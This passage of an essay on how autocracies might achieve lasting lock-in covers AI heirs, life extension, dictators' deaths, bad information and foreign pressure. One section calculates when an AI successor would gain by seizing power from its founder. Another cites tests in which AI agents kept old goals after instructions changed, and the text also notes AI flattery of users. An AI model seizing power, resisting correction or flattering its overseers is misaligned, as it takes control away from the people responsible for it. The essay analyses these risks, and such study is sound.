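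A tester would need about 17,000 quarters without a failure to show, at the same level of confidence, that an AI had an even chance of lasting a thousand years. That is feasible because simulations can run quickly and side by side, but they would cover only the kinds of situations the testers had thought of. The same models that looked almost perfect in one test did much worse when Menon and colleagues changed the starting history. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

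### Whether there is time to solve alignment

The philosopher Michael Plant saw a tension between worrying that AI will make values permanent and worrying that nobody will be able to align AI. Finnveden replied, in the comments on *AGI and Lock-in*, that the two worries are compatible, because many AI pessimists accept that alignment is achievable in principle and doubt only that people will solve it in time. He later added that aligning AI in a realistic scenario with limited time "still seems like a hard problem".

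Waiting is especially risky for an autocrat, who may be old and may face rivals building their own AI. He may die before engineers can verify that an AI successor shares his values. But if he appoints one before then, he cannot reverse the choice if its values turn out to differ from his.

### An heir that cannot be corrected

Naming a capable successor endangers a ruler, and naming a capable AI might too. Tullock's argument about sons and brothers suggests that an AI could be a fairly patient heir. Suppose it could rule for 1,000 years if it seized power now, but would otherwise have to wait 20 years for the founder to die, with a 90 percent chance of still being his choice then. If it cared only about its years in power, waiting would give it 882 years on average, so seizing power would be better only if the chance of success were above 88 percent. The threshold for the 30-year-old son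 was 45 percent.

But an AI that already ran the police and the army might well have a better than 88 percent chance. It would also have less reason to wait if the founder kept changing his choice of heir. If it had only an even chance of remaining the heir, the threshold would fall to 49 percent.

Finnveden and his coauthors would answer that a properly aligned AI would not want power for itself and would never deliberately work against the founder's goals. That is true by the definition of "properly aligned", so it helps only a ruler who can tell whether his AI is aligned. He could keep his AI successor switched off until he died, but whoever controlled the switch could then decide who succeeded him, as Togo's army did in 2005.

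Menon and colleagues note that AI agents that resist drift in their goals may be less corrigible, meaning less open to correction by the people in charge of them. In one test, they changed the goal partway through by rewriting the original instructions. The Qwen model and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen and Claude may have missed the change, since no new message announced it. A ruler would want his AI heir to follow him if he changed his mind, but to resist anyone who tried to change its goals after his death. Engineers would have to make it do both, and a mistake discovered at his death would be hard to correct because the AI was designed to stop taking orders then.

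### Whether founders would want this

Finnveden and his coauthors accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to set up an institution whose goal they could not later change. But they point out that an institution could be stable against everything except the decisions of particular people. A ruler who founded one could therefore keep the right to revise its values for as long as he lived and deny that right to everyone else.

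*AGI and Lock-in* describes how rulers might commit gradually, first securing their position for a few decades, then extending this to centuries as the technology improved and they became surer of their views. Advanced AI could also speed up technological change and make wars and shifts of power more frequent. Rulers might then invest heavily in stability just to stay in power for their own lifetimes, and find that making the arrangement last much longer required few extra resources.

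Karnofsky adds that a society keeps getting new chances to lock in its values until it does so, and may then never get a chance to undo it. If each new ruler had a 5 percent chance of choosing an AI successor, there would be a slightly better than even chance that at least one of the next 14 would choose one. The reluctance of most rulers is therefore a weak protection in the long run, provided that the technology works and that a ruler who chooses it manages to carry it out.

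### Whether reflection would lead to the same values

If moral questions have correct answers that do not depend on anyone's opinion, AIs that thought about them long and carefully might reach similar conclusions whatever values they started with. Finnveden and his coauthors treat this as a real possibility. In that case, their claim that an institution could preserve almost any values would hold only for institutions that refused to investigate some questions.

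An autocrat who cared more about his own values than about correct ones would forbid the investigation, though this could sacrifice an enormous amount of value. Dai argued in the comments on *AGI and Lock-in* that whether lock-in is feasible matters less than how much it sacrifices, since a method that works only by giving up 99 percent of the future's potential value is a poor one. Many founders would refuse to give up that much, but one who mainly wanted his own order to survive might not count most of it as a loss. He would find the sacrifice harder to make if he still had foreign rivals, because they would go on learning while his own AIs were forbidden to.

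## Death in office, ageing and life extension

Life extension, meaning medicine that slows, stops or reverses ageing, could remove an autocrat's need for an heir, human or artificial. He would then avoid both the danger of naming a successor and the risk that the successor would abandon his aims. The effect of life extension would depend on what a ruler's natural death does to his regime now, and on how long he would have kept power against his enemies if he had lived.

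### When an autocrat dies in office

Most regimes outlive a ruler who dies naturally. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) compared all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012 with autocrats who left in other ways, such as a coup, a revolt or a term limit. They summarize the main results in *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, published by Good Authority.

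| | After a natural death | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |
| Democracy followed, if the regime fell | 30% | 46% |

If the regime fell after 13 percent of leaders' deaths in office, and 30 percent of those regimes became democracies, then democracy followed about 4 percent of the deaths. The same calculation for leaders who left office in other ways gives 26 percent.

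Part of this contrast arises because a revolt that removes a ruler often removes his regime in the same week. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary year, in which just under 5 percent of autocratic regimes fall. A ruler's death is dangerous by that standard, since 13 percent of regimes fell within about a year of it. But the danger seems to pass quickly, as the share of regimes still standing dropped only from 87 to 76 percent over the next four years, or about 3 percent a year. These regimes were probably sturdier than average to begin with, since rulers who died in office had held power for 16 years on average, so some of the later stability may have little to do with how well they handled the death.

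Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain the general pattern by who is left when a ruler dies. A coup or revolt happens because people have turned against him, but a natural death doesn't require that. His ministers and generals have had years to overthrow him and have chosen not to. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a university press release, quotes the researchers' inference that dying dictators leave behind people who support the status quo and the perks it gives them.

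Suppose five ministers each hope to succeed the ruler. Each has a post worth 10 to him, and the top post is worth 30. If they fight, each has a one in five chance of winning, the losers get nothing, and there is a 40 percent chance that the fight destroys the regime and leaves even the winner with nothing. The expected value of fighting is then 0.2 × 0.6 × 30, or 3.6, for each of them. A minister does better to back a rival, even one he dislikes, if he thinks he has more than a 36 percent chance of keeping his present post.

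In Uzbekistan, Islam Karimov died in September 2016 after 25 years in power, having kept his health almost a state secret. The constitution made the chairman of the Senate his interim successor, but the elite chose the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, and the political system changed little.

Agreement on a successor is harder where a ruler has left no strong party or officer corps to organize it. Highly personalized dictatorships collapsed after 22 percent of rulers' natural deaths, against 6 percent for dictatorships with stronger institutions. Similarly, about 80 percent of personalist regimes survive the ruler's death, according to an interview in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023). When Sékou Touré of Guinea died in 1984, soldiers seized power before his party had settled on a successor, then dissolved the party and abolished the constitution. Their leader, Lansana Conté, died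 in office in 2008, and soldiers took over again within hours.

Such cases make up a small share of regime collapses. Thirteen percent of 79 deaths is about ten regimes, while 226 regimes fell between 1946 and 2010. If no autocrat had died naturally and nothing else had changed, the half-life of an autocratic regime would have been less than a year longer. At least at past rates, life extension would matter much more to individual rulers than to their regimes.

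### Assassinations compared with natural deaths

Assassination also removes a ruler while leaving most of his allies in place, but it seems to change more. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared autocrats whom assassins killed with autocrats who survived an attempt. They looked only at countries with attempts because such countries are unusual, and comparing them with quieter ones would mislead. Once somebody has fired a gun or planted a bomb, luck decides much of the outcome. In November 1939, for example, a bomb in a Munich beer hall killed eight people minutes after Hitler had left.

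NBER's summary *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008) reports that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move toward democracy in the year after a successful assassination of an autocrat than after a failed attempt. Assassinations of democratic leaders did not substantially change institutions.

The 13 points are the difference between successful and failed attempts, so they would include any tightening of control by rulers who survived. A move toward democracy can also fall well short of free elections. Still, luck largely determines whether an attempt succeeds, so this is better evidence that individual rulers matter than the record of natural deaths is.

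The two results are compatible. An autocrat who dies of natural causes has usually defeated his rivals, and his allies may have had months of rumours about his health to prepare. An assassin can kill a ruler whose allies are still divided and have made no plans. Even then the regime often survives, as Iran's did after the killing of Ali Khamenei. Life extension would not protect a ruler from assassins.

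### How much longer rulers would last without ageing

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated that autocrats who did not age would rule about four years longer on average. He gave the figure in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (2018), and does not appear to have published the model behind it.

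He used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool of survival analysis. In a simple version, the risk that a ruler loses power after t years is h₀(t) × e^(b × age), where h₀(t) is the risk that all rulers share after t years in office and each extra year of age multiplies the risk by e^b. If each year of age raised the risk by 3 percent, an 80-year-old would face about 2.4 times the risk of a 50-year-old who had ruled equally long. To model a world without ageing, one holds age fixed while the years in office continue to rise.

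Sandberg described the risk of losing power as high at first, because a new dictator has many enemies around him, and falling as he gets rid of them. The risk then stays fairly low and climbs slowly, partly because of ageing. Sandberg thought few dictators grow too old to hold on to power, because ambitious men around them overthrow most of them first.

Sandberg put the average tenure before any life extension at 12 years or more, while other data give about seven. Natural deaths explain a little of the difference, because the seven-year average in Good Authority's summary covers only rulers who left in other ways. Svolik's counts imply roughly 470 autocrats between 1946 and 2008, so about one in six died naturally in office. Counting 16 years for each of them and seven for the rest gives an average of about eight and a half years. The rest of the gap probably comes from Sandberg's choice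 of rulers. He seems to have used an index to select the most authoritarian leaders, which would exclude many weaker ones who fell quickly.

The four-year figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the gain from ending ageing depends heavily on a ruler's other risks. Suppose a ruler would die of old age after L years in office and faces a constant yearly risk h of losing power in other ways. His chance of still being in power at time t is e^(−ht) until year L and zero after that. Adding up those chances over time gives an average tenure of (1 − e^(−hL)) / h. Without ageing there is no such limit, so the average is 1/h. The table uses L = 25 years.

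| Yearly risk from other causes | Average tenure with ageing | Average tenure without ageing | Chance of ruling for 100 years without ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10.8 years | 12.5 years | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 2% | 19.7 years | 50 years | 14% |
| 0.5% | 23.5 years | 200 years | 61% |

A ruler in constant danger gains less than two years from life extension, because he would probably have fallen before he grew old. A very secure ruler gains more than 170 years. Sandberg's result corresponds to a yearly risk of losing power of a little under 6 percent. At that risk, life extension would raise the average time in power from about 13 years to about 17.

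His disagreement with Caplan over Stalin is about which row applies. Stalin, who according to Wiblin and Harris had a programme to make himself immortal, died in 1953. Caplan had told the same podcast that an ageless Stalin would have had an 80 percent chance of still ruling in 2018. That implies a risk of losing power of about a third of one percent a year. At 8 percent a year, his chance of lasting those 65 years would have been about half a percent. Caplan's figure looks too high, since even a ruler whom no colleague dared to challenge could lose a war. But by the 1950s Stalin was also much safer than the average autocrat, so the average is a poor guide to his risk.

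### The few who might stay for centuries

The philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt made this objection in the discussion of his essay *Against immortality?* (2022). He found Sandberg's result only somewhat reassuring because he worried about the rare dictator who holds power for a very long time. He doubted that the existing data were rich enough to show it if 2 percent of dictators could keep control of their countries for a thousand years.

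A calculation supports him. Suppose that 98 percent of rulers face an 8 percent yearly risk and the other 2 percent face only 0.1 percent, with the same 25-year limit. Of 300 rulers, about 46 would last until old age removed them, compared with about 41 if all 300 faced the 8 percent risk. Chance alone could shift either count by about six, so a researcher could not tell the two cases apart. Yet if ageing ended, the average tenure would be about 32 years with the low-risk rulers and 12.5 years without them. Nobody has ruled for centuries, so any estimate of the risk such a ruler would face is a guess.

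Yoav Ravid argues in a comment on Howard's *Forever Leaders* (2024) that leaders of dictatorships and democracies differ less in their average time in office than in how much it varies. Autocracy produces many short reigns and a few very long ones, and life extension would lengthen the long ones.

Old age is already the main threat to those long-serving rulers. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) covers the 181 leaders who held power in autocracies other than monarchies at some point between 1992 and 2019. The table shows how those who had ruled for at least 20 years left office, and how often democracy followed within a year.

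| Rulers with 20 years or more in power | Died in office | Democracy followed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 24% |
| Personalist | 40% | 20% |
| Personalist and at least 65 years old | 50% | 8% |

Protest was the second most common exit, removing 24 percent of all these long-serving rulers, while coups removed only 10 percent. Personalist rulers were more likely to fall in a civil war than in a coup. The percentages rest on few cases, especially in the last row, where 8 percent could be one ruler out of 12. But the pattern fits Svolik's finding that rulers who escape their allies' control usually leave for reasons unrelated to those allies, and these are the rulers life extension would help most.

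Sandberg suggested term limits to stop people from holding powerful positions indefinitely. Term limits work least well against the most secure autocrats. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research by Kristin McKie, who found that about a third of leaders who reached the end of their final permitted term between 1975 and 2018 tried to get round the limit, and about half of those failed. Between 1992 and 2009, thirteen authoritarian leaders extended their terms, and twelve of them ruled for at least another decade, died in office, or both.

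Life extension would also keep a dictator's opponents alive. One participant in the discussion of Cotton-Barratt's essay argued that highly talented, well-meaning people will far outnumber would-be dictators and cooperate better, so they would gain more from longer lives. Cotton-Barratt replied that a dictator could use violence against the people he most feared. Living longer does little for people who cannot meet or publish, so the disagreement depends on whether a secure regime can stop its opponents from organizing.

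### How rulers behave as they age

Autocrats have been getting older without any special medicine. In the conference paper *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup finds that dictators' average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while democratic leaders' average has stayed at about 55. His results suggest that the rise is due more to dictators living longer through better medicine and getting better at avoiding removal than to their taking power later in life. He also links older dictators to lower growth, more repression and more international conflict.

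The effect of life extension depends on whether these harms come from a ruler's age or from his many years in power. An ageless ruler would avoid the effects of old age but suffer more from any effects of long rule. The two are hard to separate because old rulers have usually been in office for a long time.

Economic growth may suffer under an old ruler because he has little future to plan for. *No Country for Old Men* models a dictator who spreads his country's resources over his reign, and predicts slower growth when he expects a shorter one, whether because of his health or his enemies. Data on dictators from 116 countries support the prediction. If wealth he leaves in the economy grows by 5 percent a year, but he loses it when he loses power, then at an 8 percent yearly risk of losing power each $100 he leaves is worth about $97 to him on average a year later, so he would rather take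 it now. At a 0.5 percent risk it is worth about $104, and he has a reason to wait. An ageless and secure dictator might therefore run the economy better than an ailing one, though he could still spend the gains on his army.

Repression seems to depend more on long tenure. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that it increased toward the end of long reigns however the ruler left, and increased most when he died in office. They argue that after decades in power he has few other tools left. Repression also tends to ease in the five years after a ruler leaves, especially a personalist one who has governed for 20 years or more. They suggest this may be a return to normal after an unusually harsh period. People often live under a milder government after a dictator's death even when the regime survives, as in the Soviet Union after Stalin. Life extension would take that relief away, and for most people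 living under long-serving dictators this may be a bigger loss than losing the small chance of democracy.

Ageing can also lead a ruler to hold elections. Tanaka (2017), in *Aging gracefully?*, starts from a version of Kokkonen and Sundell's coordination problem, in which allies become less loyal as a ruler ages. When Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire was dying of cancer in 1997, his soldiers refused to fight the rebels advancing on the capital. A ruler who fears losing his allies' support can hold a competitive election, which may strengthen his position and, if he loses, give him a safer way to leave office. Between 1960 and 2012, older autocrats were more likely to hold such elections. The link was clear in personalist regimes and absent in one-party regimes, where allies can expect the party to manage the succession.

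Among the rulers Tanaka studied, 66 percent of those who had held competitive elections avoided exile, prosecution and execution after leaving office, compared with 50 percent of those who had not. The elections may not have caused the difference, because less hated rulers may have been more willing to hold them. But if Tanaka is right about why old autocrats hold competitive elections, an ageless ruler would have less reason to take the risk.

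Tanaka's argument is compatible with the evidence that long-serving rulers are safer from their allies, because a ruler's years in power and his age can work in opposite directions. Years in power let him remove rivals and learn whom to trust, while old age makes his allies think about the next ruler. Life extension would let him keep the advantages of forty years in office without the weakness that now comes with them, and the slow rise in risk late in a reign that Sandberg described might largely disappear.

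A well-established ruler can survive considerable weakness, as Paul Biya has in Cameroon. Biya is 93 and has been president since 1982. His current term ends in November 2032, shortly before his 100th birthday. Times of Oman's *Africa's ageing autocrats fight to stay in power*, published in August 2026, reports that he had spent two and a half months in Geneva, issuing decrees while his allies ran the government. The vice presidency was vacant, and several allies reportedly hoped to succeed him. An analyst warned that their rivalry could end in a coup. In Uganda, where Yoweri Museveni is 81 and has ruled since 1986, his son commands the military and ordered the closure of several media outlets in July.

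### Allies and heirs of a ruler who does not age

The people around an ageless ruler would have to reconsider their prospects. Tullock's young heir can wait because his father will die. If the father will not, the heir gains by waiting only if somebody else removes the father. An heir to a ruler with a 0.5 percent yearly risk would wait 200 years on average, so a coup with even a modest chance of success might look better. Sandberg expected the people around a dictator to lose patience eventually.

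On the other hand, allies would no longer have to fear a struggle after the ruler's death, so the coordination problem would largely go away. A ruler who controlled the treatment could also give it to loyal generals and withhold it from others, and would have a stronger hold over them than money provides.

The historical record doesn't show which effect would be larger. Coups against long-serving rulers are rare now, which suggests subordinates can be very patient. But they have always known the ruler would die, and some were surely waiting for it.

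### How far life extension has come

As of 2026, no treatment can keep a ruler young. The longest documented human life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 aged 122, and no trial appears to have shown that a drug slows human ageing as a whole. Sandberg said in 2018 that researchers could already intervene in most of the basic processes of ageing, but that getting this work from the laboratory to the clinic would take a long time. That still seems about right. Rulers are interested in living longer. In September 2025 a live microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping discussing organ transplants and the possibility that people might live to 150 this century.

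Progress may well come in small steps. A treatment that raised the 25-year limit to 35 would add about one year to the average tenure of a ruler with an 8 percent yearly risk and almost nine years for a ruler with a 0.5 percent risk. Gradual progress would give other people time to notice the effect on the most secure autocrats and respond, although those autocrats would be the hardest to remove by then. Cotton-Barratt thinks ending ageing is probably desirable eventually but leans toward waiting until societies can handle it. Other participants in the discussion objected that billions of people would die in the meantime.

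Even stopping ageing completely would not let one person rule forever. In rich countries, roughly one thirty-year-old in a thousand dies each year, mostly from accidents, suicide and disease. A ruler who faced that risk every year would have an even chance of dying within about 700 years, even if nobody tried to overthrow him. He could reduce the risk with bodyguards and good doctors, but a regime meant to last many thousands of years would probably still need a successor.

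## Bad information, economic decline and foreign pressure

A ruler with loyal forces, a faithful heir and excellent doctors could still lose power by misjudging his people, running out of money or losing a war. Rulers often start the wars and cause the crises that ruin them, sometimes because nobody dared to tell them the plan was bad.

### What a feared ruler hears

The economist Ronald Wintrobe called the underlying problem the dictator's dilemma. A ruler who can punish anyone for disloyalty gives everyone a reason to look loyal, so the more people fear him, the less he learns from what they say. He cannot tell his supporters from people who are waiting for a chance to turn on him. Wintrobe thought this was why dictators spend heavily on rewards as well as police.

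Officials have the same reason to hide bad news. Suppose a province has a 30 percent chance of being close to revolt, and its governor always reports calm when it is calm. When revolt is close, a governor who feels safe admits it nine times in ten, so if he reports calm, the ruler can lower his estimate of the risk from 30 percent to 4 percent. A frightened governor admits it only one time in ten, so his report of calm lowers the estimate only to 28 percent. The ruler has learned almost nothing, and if he takes the report at face value, he is worse off than if he had not asked.

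In 1958 Chinese officials who wanted to please Mao greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain from the villages based on the false figures. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in a private letter to Mao in 1959. Mao dismissed him, and officials kept inflating their reports. Tens of millions of people starved. Mao still led the party when he died in 1976, so bad information can cause a catastrophe without removing the ruler responsible.

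Rulers know about the problem and try to get around it. The political scientist Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, mentions petition systems and opinion polls that only officials may read. Rulers use these to learn what people think without letting people learn what everyone else thinks, since angry people may act if they learn how many others are angry.

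### How often rulers' mistakes have led to democracy

In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined 270 moves toward democracy between 1800 and 2015 to see whether the ruler had intended them. He counted a choice as a mistake if another feasible choice would have given the regime a better chance of survival, judged by the real odds at the time. A poor choice that followed logically from false beliefs was therefore a mistake, but a sensible gamble that failed was not.

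Because scholars disagree about what counts as democratization, Treisman used eight definitions. Rulers' mistakes probably contributed to between 67 and 85 percent of episodes of democratization, depending on the definition, and to 74 percent on average. Rulers chose democracy deliberately in 23 percent of episodes and fell without having made a clear mistake in only 3 percent.

| Mistake by the ruler or his inner circle | Average share of episodes |
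|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26% |
| Repression that provoked more opposition | 22% |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% |
| A major failure of domestic policy | 18% |
| A major failure of foreign policy | 17% |
| Alienating civilian allies | 15% |
| Refusing concessions that could have calmed the opposition | 13% |
| Too little repression, surveillance or censorship | 12% |
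| Concessions that strengthened the opposition | 10% |
| Choosing a leader who undermined the regime | 8% |

The shares add up to more than 74 percent because rulers made two or more mistakes in half of the episodes. Therefore, a ruler who had avoided one kind of mistake might well have lost power because of another.

Many of these mistakes began with a false belief. Leopoldo Galtieri, the general who ruled Argentina, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 thinking a British military response "absolutely improbable". Britain sent a fleet, Argentina surrendered within three months, and the junta lost its hold on power. Before Nicaragua's 1990 election, polls gave President Daniel Ortega a huge lead. He was writing his acceptance speech when voting ended, but he lost. Treisman points out that polls mislead when frightened people refuse to answer or lie. Ortega regained the presidency in 2007,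 and before the 2021 election his government jailed the main opposition candidates.

Treisman studied only countries that moved toward democracy, so his figures don't show how dangerous mistakes are, and he makes no general causal claim. Measuring the danger would also require knowing how many rulers made mistakes and stayed in power, which nobody has counted. Suppose 100 rulers lost power in such transitions, 74 of them after a mistake, while 900 others stayed in power through similar crises. If 600 of those 900 had also made mistakes, then 11 percent of the rulers who made one fell, compared with 8 percent of those who did not. If only 300 had made mistakes, the rates would be 20 percent and 4 percent.

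Hindsight is another difficulty, because a historian who knows that a ruler fell can nearly always find something the ruler should have done differently. Treisman had an assistant classify 14 episodes independently, and both attributed 12 to mistakes. This shows that the method gives consistent results, but the assistant used the same sources and knew how each episode ended.

Mistakes contributed to 59 percent of the episodes before 1927 and 79 percent of those since 1963. The share rose even as rulers acquired telephones, opinion polls and modern intelligence services, so better information may not be enough to prevent mistakes. The rise may partly reflect better evidence, since the share was also higher, at 81 percent, in the episodes with the best sources.

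### Whether AI would tell a ruler the truth

The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn dictatorships' desire to concentrate all information and power in one place from an old weakness into a decisive advantage. A government that recorded what everyone said and did could use machine learning to work out what they wanted and manipulate them. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues instead that AI can undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*).

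They argue that officials whose careers depend on a number will falsify it, and that a system that learns from false numbers will make false predictions. Acting on those predictions can then produce more misleading data. If the system sends more police to a district because past arrests were high there, the police will make more arrests, which will seem to confirm that the district is dangerous. Democracies have this problem too, but journalists, courts and opposition parties can expose it. Farrell later described the article's bold statements as "plausibility claims" and pointed to the work of the political scientist Eddie Yang for a real test.

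Yang started with 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge how politically sensitive posts were. The abstract of his paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that AI became less accurate at censorship where there had been more censorship and repression before. People who expect punishment leave out what the censor is looking for, so the AI never learns to recognize it. According to Farrell, much more data of the same kind barely helped the model. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China did not censor, improved it significantly.

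A censor's AI therefore works better if people elsewhere can speak freely. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, by Yang and Margaret Roberts, describes how data from democracies improve the tools of repression, while censorship and propaganda affect the AI that democracies build. An autocracy that conquered or silenced every free country would lose this outside source of data.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that censors are using much more capable AI but still lack good data. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked data set whose exact origin is unknown. Some analysts took it as a sign that language models were replacing thousands of human censors. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at Berkeley, expected such models to be much more efficient and precise than keyword filters. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports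 that people respond to such systems by censoring themselves and using coded language, which leaves the AI with less to learn from.

Propaganda also gets into the models through their training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million articles from state media and found that such articles make up as much as 17.8 percent of the web text in Uyghur, the language of a minority that China's government represses severely. An official who asked a model trained on this text what Uyghurs thought might get his own government's view of them. The study found smaller but still substantial shares in several other languages with little text online. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that guardrails, the limits on what a model will discuss, can reproduce a state's censorship.

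Chinese law makes this more likely. According to Lawfare, the rules on generative AI require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and to restrict content that might subvert state power. But those rules govern services for the public and don't stop the leadership from using an uncensored model. Modern language models are also trained on a great deal of foreign text, which gives them much of what Yang's model gained from Twitter. His results therefore probably describe the censorship software of the early 2020s better than the AI a well-advised ruler could have today.

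Such a ruler would still have to want the truth. An AI adviser has an advantage over a frightened minister because it has no career to protect. But developers train models partly on people's approval, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model flatter users. A ruler who rewarded pleasing answers and retrained the systems that gave unpleasant ones would recreate the dictator's dilemma with AI advisers.

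Another of Farrell's readers doubted that any of this decides whether a regime survives. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 with poor information, and the reader attributed its survival to a cohesive elite and close ties with the army. Such regimes can probably survive many errors. The dictator's dilemma matters most when an error is large enough to set the army or a foreign power against the ruler.

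### Economic crisis and an AI-run economy

Economic crises threaten autocracies, but studies that counted only moves to democracy missed this. Geddes and colleagues note that the collapses that did not lead to democracy were disproportionately those of military and personalist regimes in poorer countries. One would expect a crisis to hurt such regimes badly. Treisman's *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason* (2012) found that faster growth improves a leader's chance of staying in power in the short run.

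An economic crisis can bring down a ruler through mass protest or by turning his own allies against him. Asterisk's *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman's popular account of his research, describes how the Great Depression wrecked Ecuador's economy in the 1930s. Strikes and mass protests forced out the fraudulently elected president, Juan de Dios Martínez Mera, and an unusually free election followed. The winner later declared himself dictator, and the army removed him. In Indonesia in 1998, the currency collapsed, prices soared and rioters burned parts of Jakarta. Suharto's ministers and generals abandoned him, and he resigned after 32 years in power.

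Other rulers have survived far worse. North Korea's ruling family kept power through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people or more. Venezuela's economy shrank by roughly three quarters between 2013 and 2021, and Nicolás Maduro remained president throughout.

Part of the explanation is that a ruler can choose who suffers. Suppose a government takes in 100 a year and spends 40 on the army and its political allies and 60 on everyone else. If its income falls to 70, it can still pay the army and allies in full by cutting everyone else's share in half. It doesn't have to cut what it gives the people who could overthrow it until its income drops below 40. Maduro also let officers profit from food imports and mining, which cost his treasury little up front. A crisis is therefore most dangerous to a ruler who depends on broad public support or on many expensive allies.

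An AI-run economy could protect a ruler by growing quickly and by making police and soldiers cheaper. If machines cut the cost of the army and allies in the example from 40 to 10, the government could lose 90 percent of its income and still pay for them.

Whether AI would also prevent crises is much less certain. Soviet planners never had accurate figures from factory managers, who hid capacity to get easier targets. AI could check such reports against satellite images and electricity use, which would probably improve planning. But a single planning system would make its mistakes across the whole economy at once, whereas thousands of firms with different plans do not all fail together. A foreign state could also cause a crisis deliberately by cutting off chips, energy or customers, as long as the economy still needed them.

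Prosperity carries some risk for an autocracy. Treisman found that higher income makes a country more democratic over 10 to 20 years, usually after the incumbent leader has left office. He attributes the delay partly to leaders growing more conservative the longer they rule. If he is right, an ageless ruler of a rich autocracy could postpone democratization for as long as he stayed in power. The effect of income might also disappear if AI did the work, since the income would no longer come from citizens whose skills the state needed.

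### Defeat and removal from abroad

Foreign intervention removed only 16 of the 303 autocrats in Svolik's count. Over roughly 4,500 country-years of autocracy, that is a risk of about 0.36 percent a year. At that rate, a ruling group that faced no other danger would have an even chance of surviving about 195 years and about a 3 percent chance of surviving a thousand.

That rate comes from a period without a world war, which can destroy even a regime that is secure at home. Hitler's control of Germany hardly weakened while he was losing the Second World War. The officers who tried to kill him in July 1944 failed, and most of the army fought until Soviet troops were in Berlin. In 1945 the Allies occupied all of Germany and dissolved its government. Obedient machines might have protected Hitler from his officers, but they would have saved his regime only if they had also been better than the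 Allies' weapons.

Autocrats have often started the wars that removed them. Idi Amin's troops invaded Tanzania in 1978, and the Tanzanian army drove him out of Uganda the next year. The colonels who ruled Greece backed a coup in Cyprus in 1974. Turkey then invaded the island, and the Greek regime collapsed within days. Better advice might have kept these men in office longer, as Caplan argued about Hitler.

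On 3 January 2026 US forces raided Caracas, captured Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. The Venezuelan army had kept him in office after he lost the 2024 election, but it could not protect him from a much stronger foreign military. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president within days, and the ruling party and the army stayed in place. She released some political prisoners and opened the oil industry further to foreign companies, and the US government worked with her instead of installing the opposition.

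Under Geddes and colleagues' rules, Maduro's capture looks like a change of leader within a surviving regime. One could argue that the regime ended, since a regime is partly defined by who shapes policy and the United States gained great influence over Venezuela's. Eight weeks later, US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, and again the regime survived. Foreign powers removed two autocrats in 2026, compared with an average of one every four years in Svolik's data, but they occupied neither country. Foreign force also doesn't usually bring democracy. Fewer than one in five autocracies that fell to coercion, foreign or domestic, became democracies, compared with nearly three quarters of those that ended through elections or changes made by insiders.

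Richer and freer neighbours can threaten an autocracy without using force. More than two and a half million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. Many of those who remained watched West German television. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, thousands more East Germans left, which encouraged the protests that ended the East German regime. North Korea also borders a much richer country, but it has survived by letting almost nobody leave and punishing people who watch South Korean films.

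As Caplan described, a closed country tends to fall behind its rivals. AI that could do research might reduce this disadvantage, because a regime could advance without sending its scientists abroad. The AI would still have learned from foreign books and websites unless the regime built it without them, which would probably make it less capable.

### Why lasting lock-in seems to need an unrivalled power

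To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime needs a total risk of ending below 0.07 percent a year, about a fifth of the risk that foreign intervention alone has posed since the war. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden et al.) avoids this problem by assuming an institution with "uncontested military and economic dominance", at least for a time, and then examines what could still destroy it.

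Such an institution would keep copies of everything it needed all over the Earth, so only a global disaster could stop it from rebuilding. Natural disasters on that scale are rare, and they would threaten a civilization mainly by throwing up enough dust to block the sun for several years. An AI civilization could prepare for this with power sources that do not need sunlight.

Human opponents would be easier to handle. A dominant institution could build enough loyal AI systems to outnumber everyone else, and it could easily watch possible rivals. The authors think it might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a competitor of similar strength, or leaving to settle space beyond its reach. No single country could do this to foreign states with their own armies.

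A despot who dominated the world would also have no richer neighbour, as Caplan feared. A reader of his Econlib post thought such a despot could no longer use a foreign enemy to justify his powers. This seems a modest loss, since rulers can invent traitors at home, as Stalin did.

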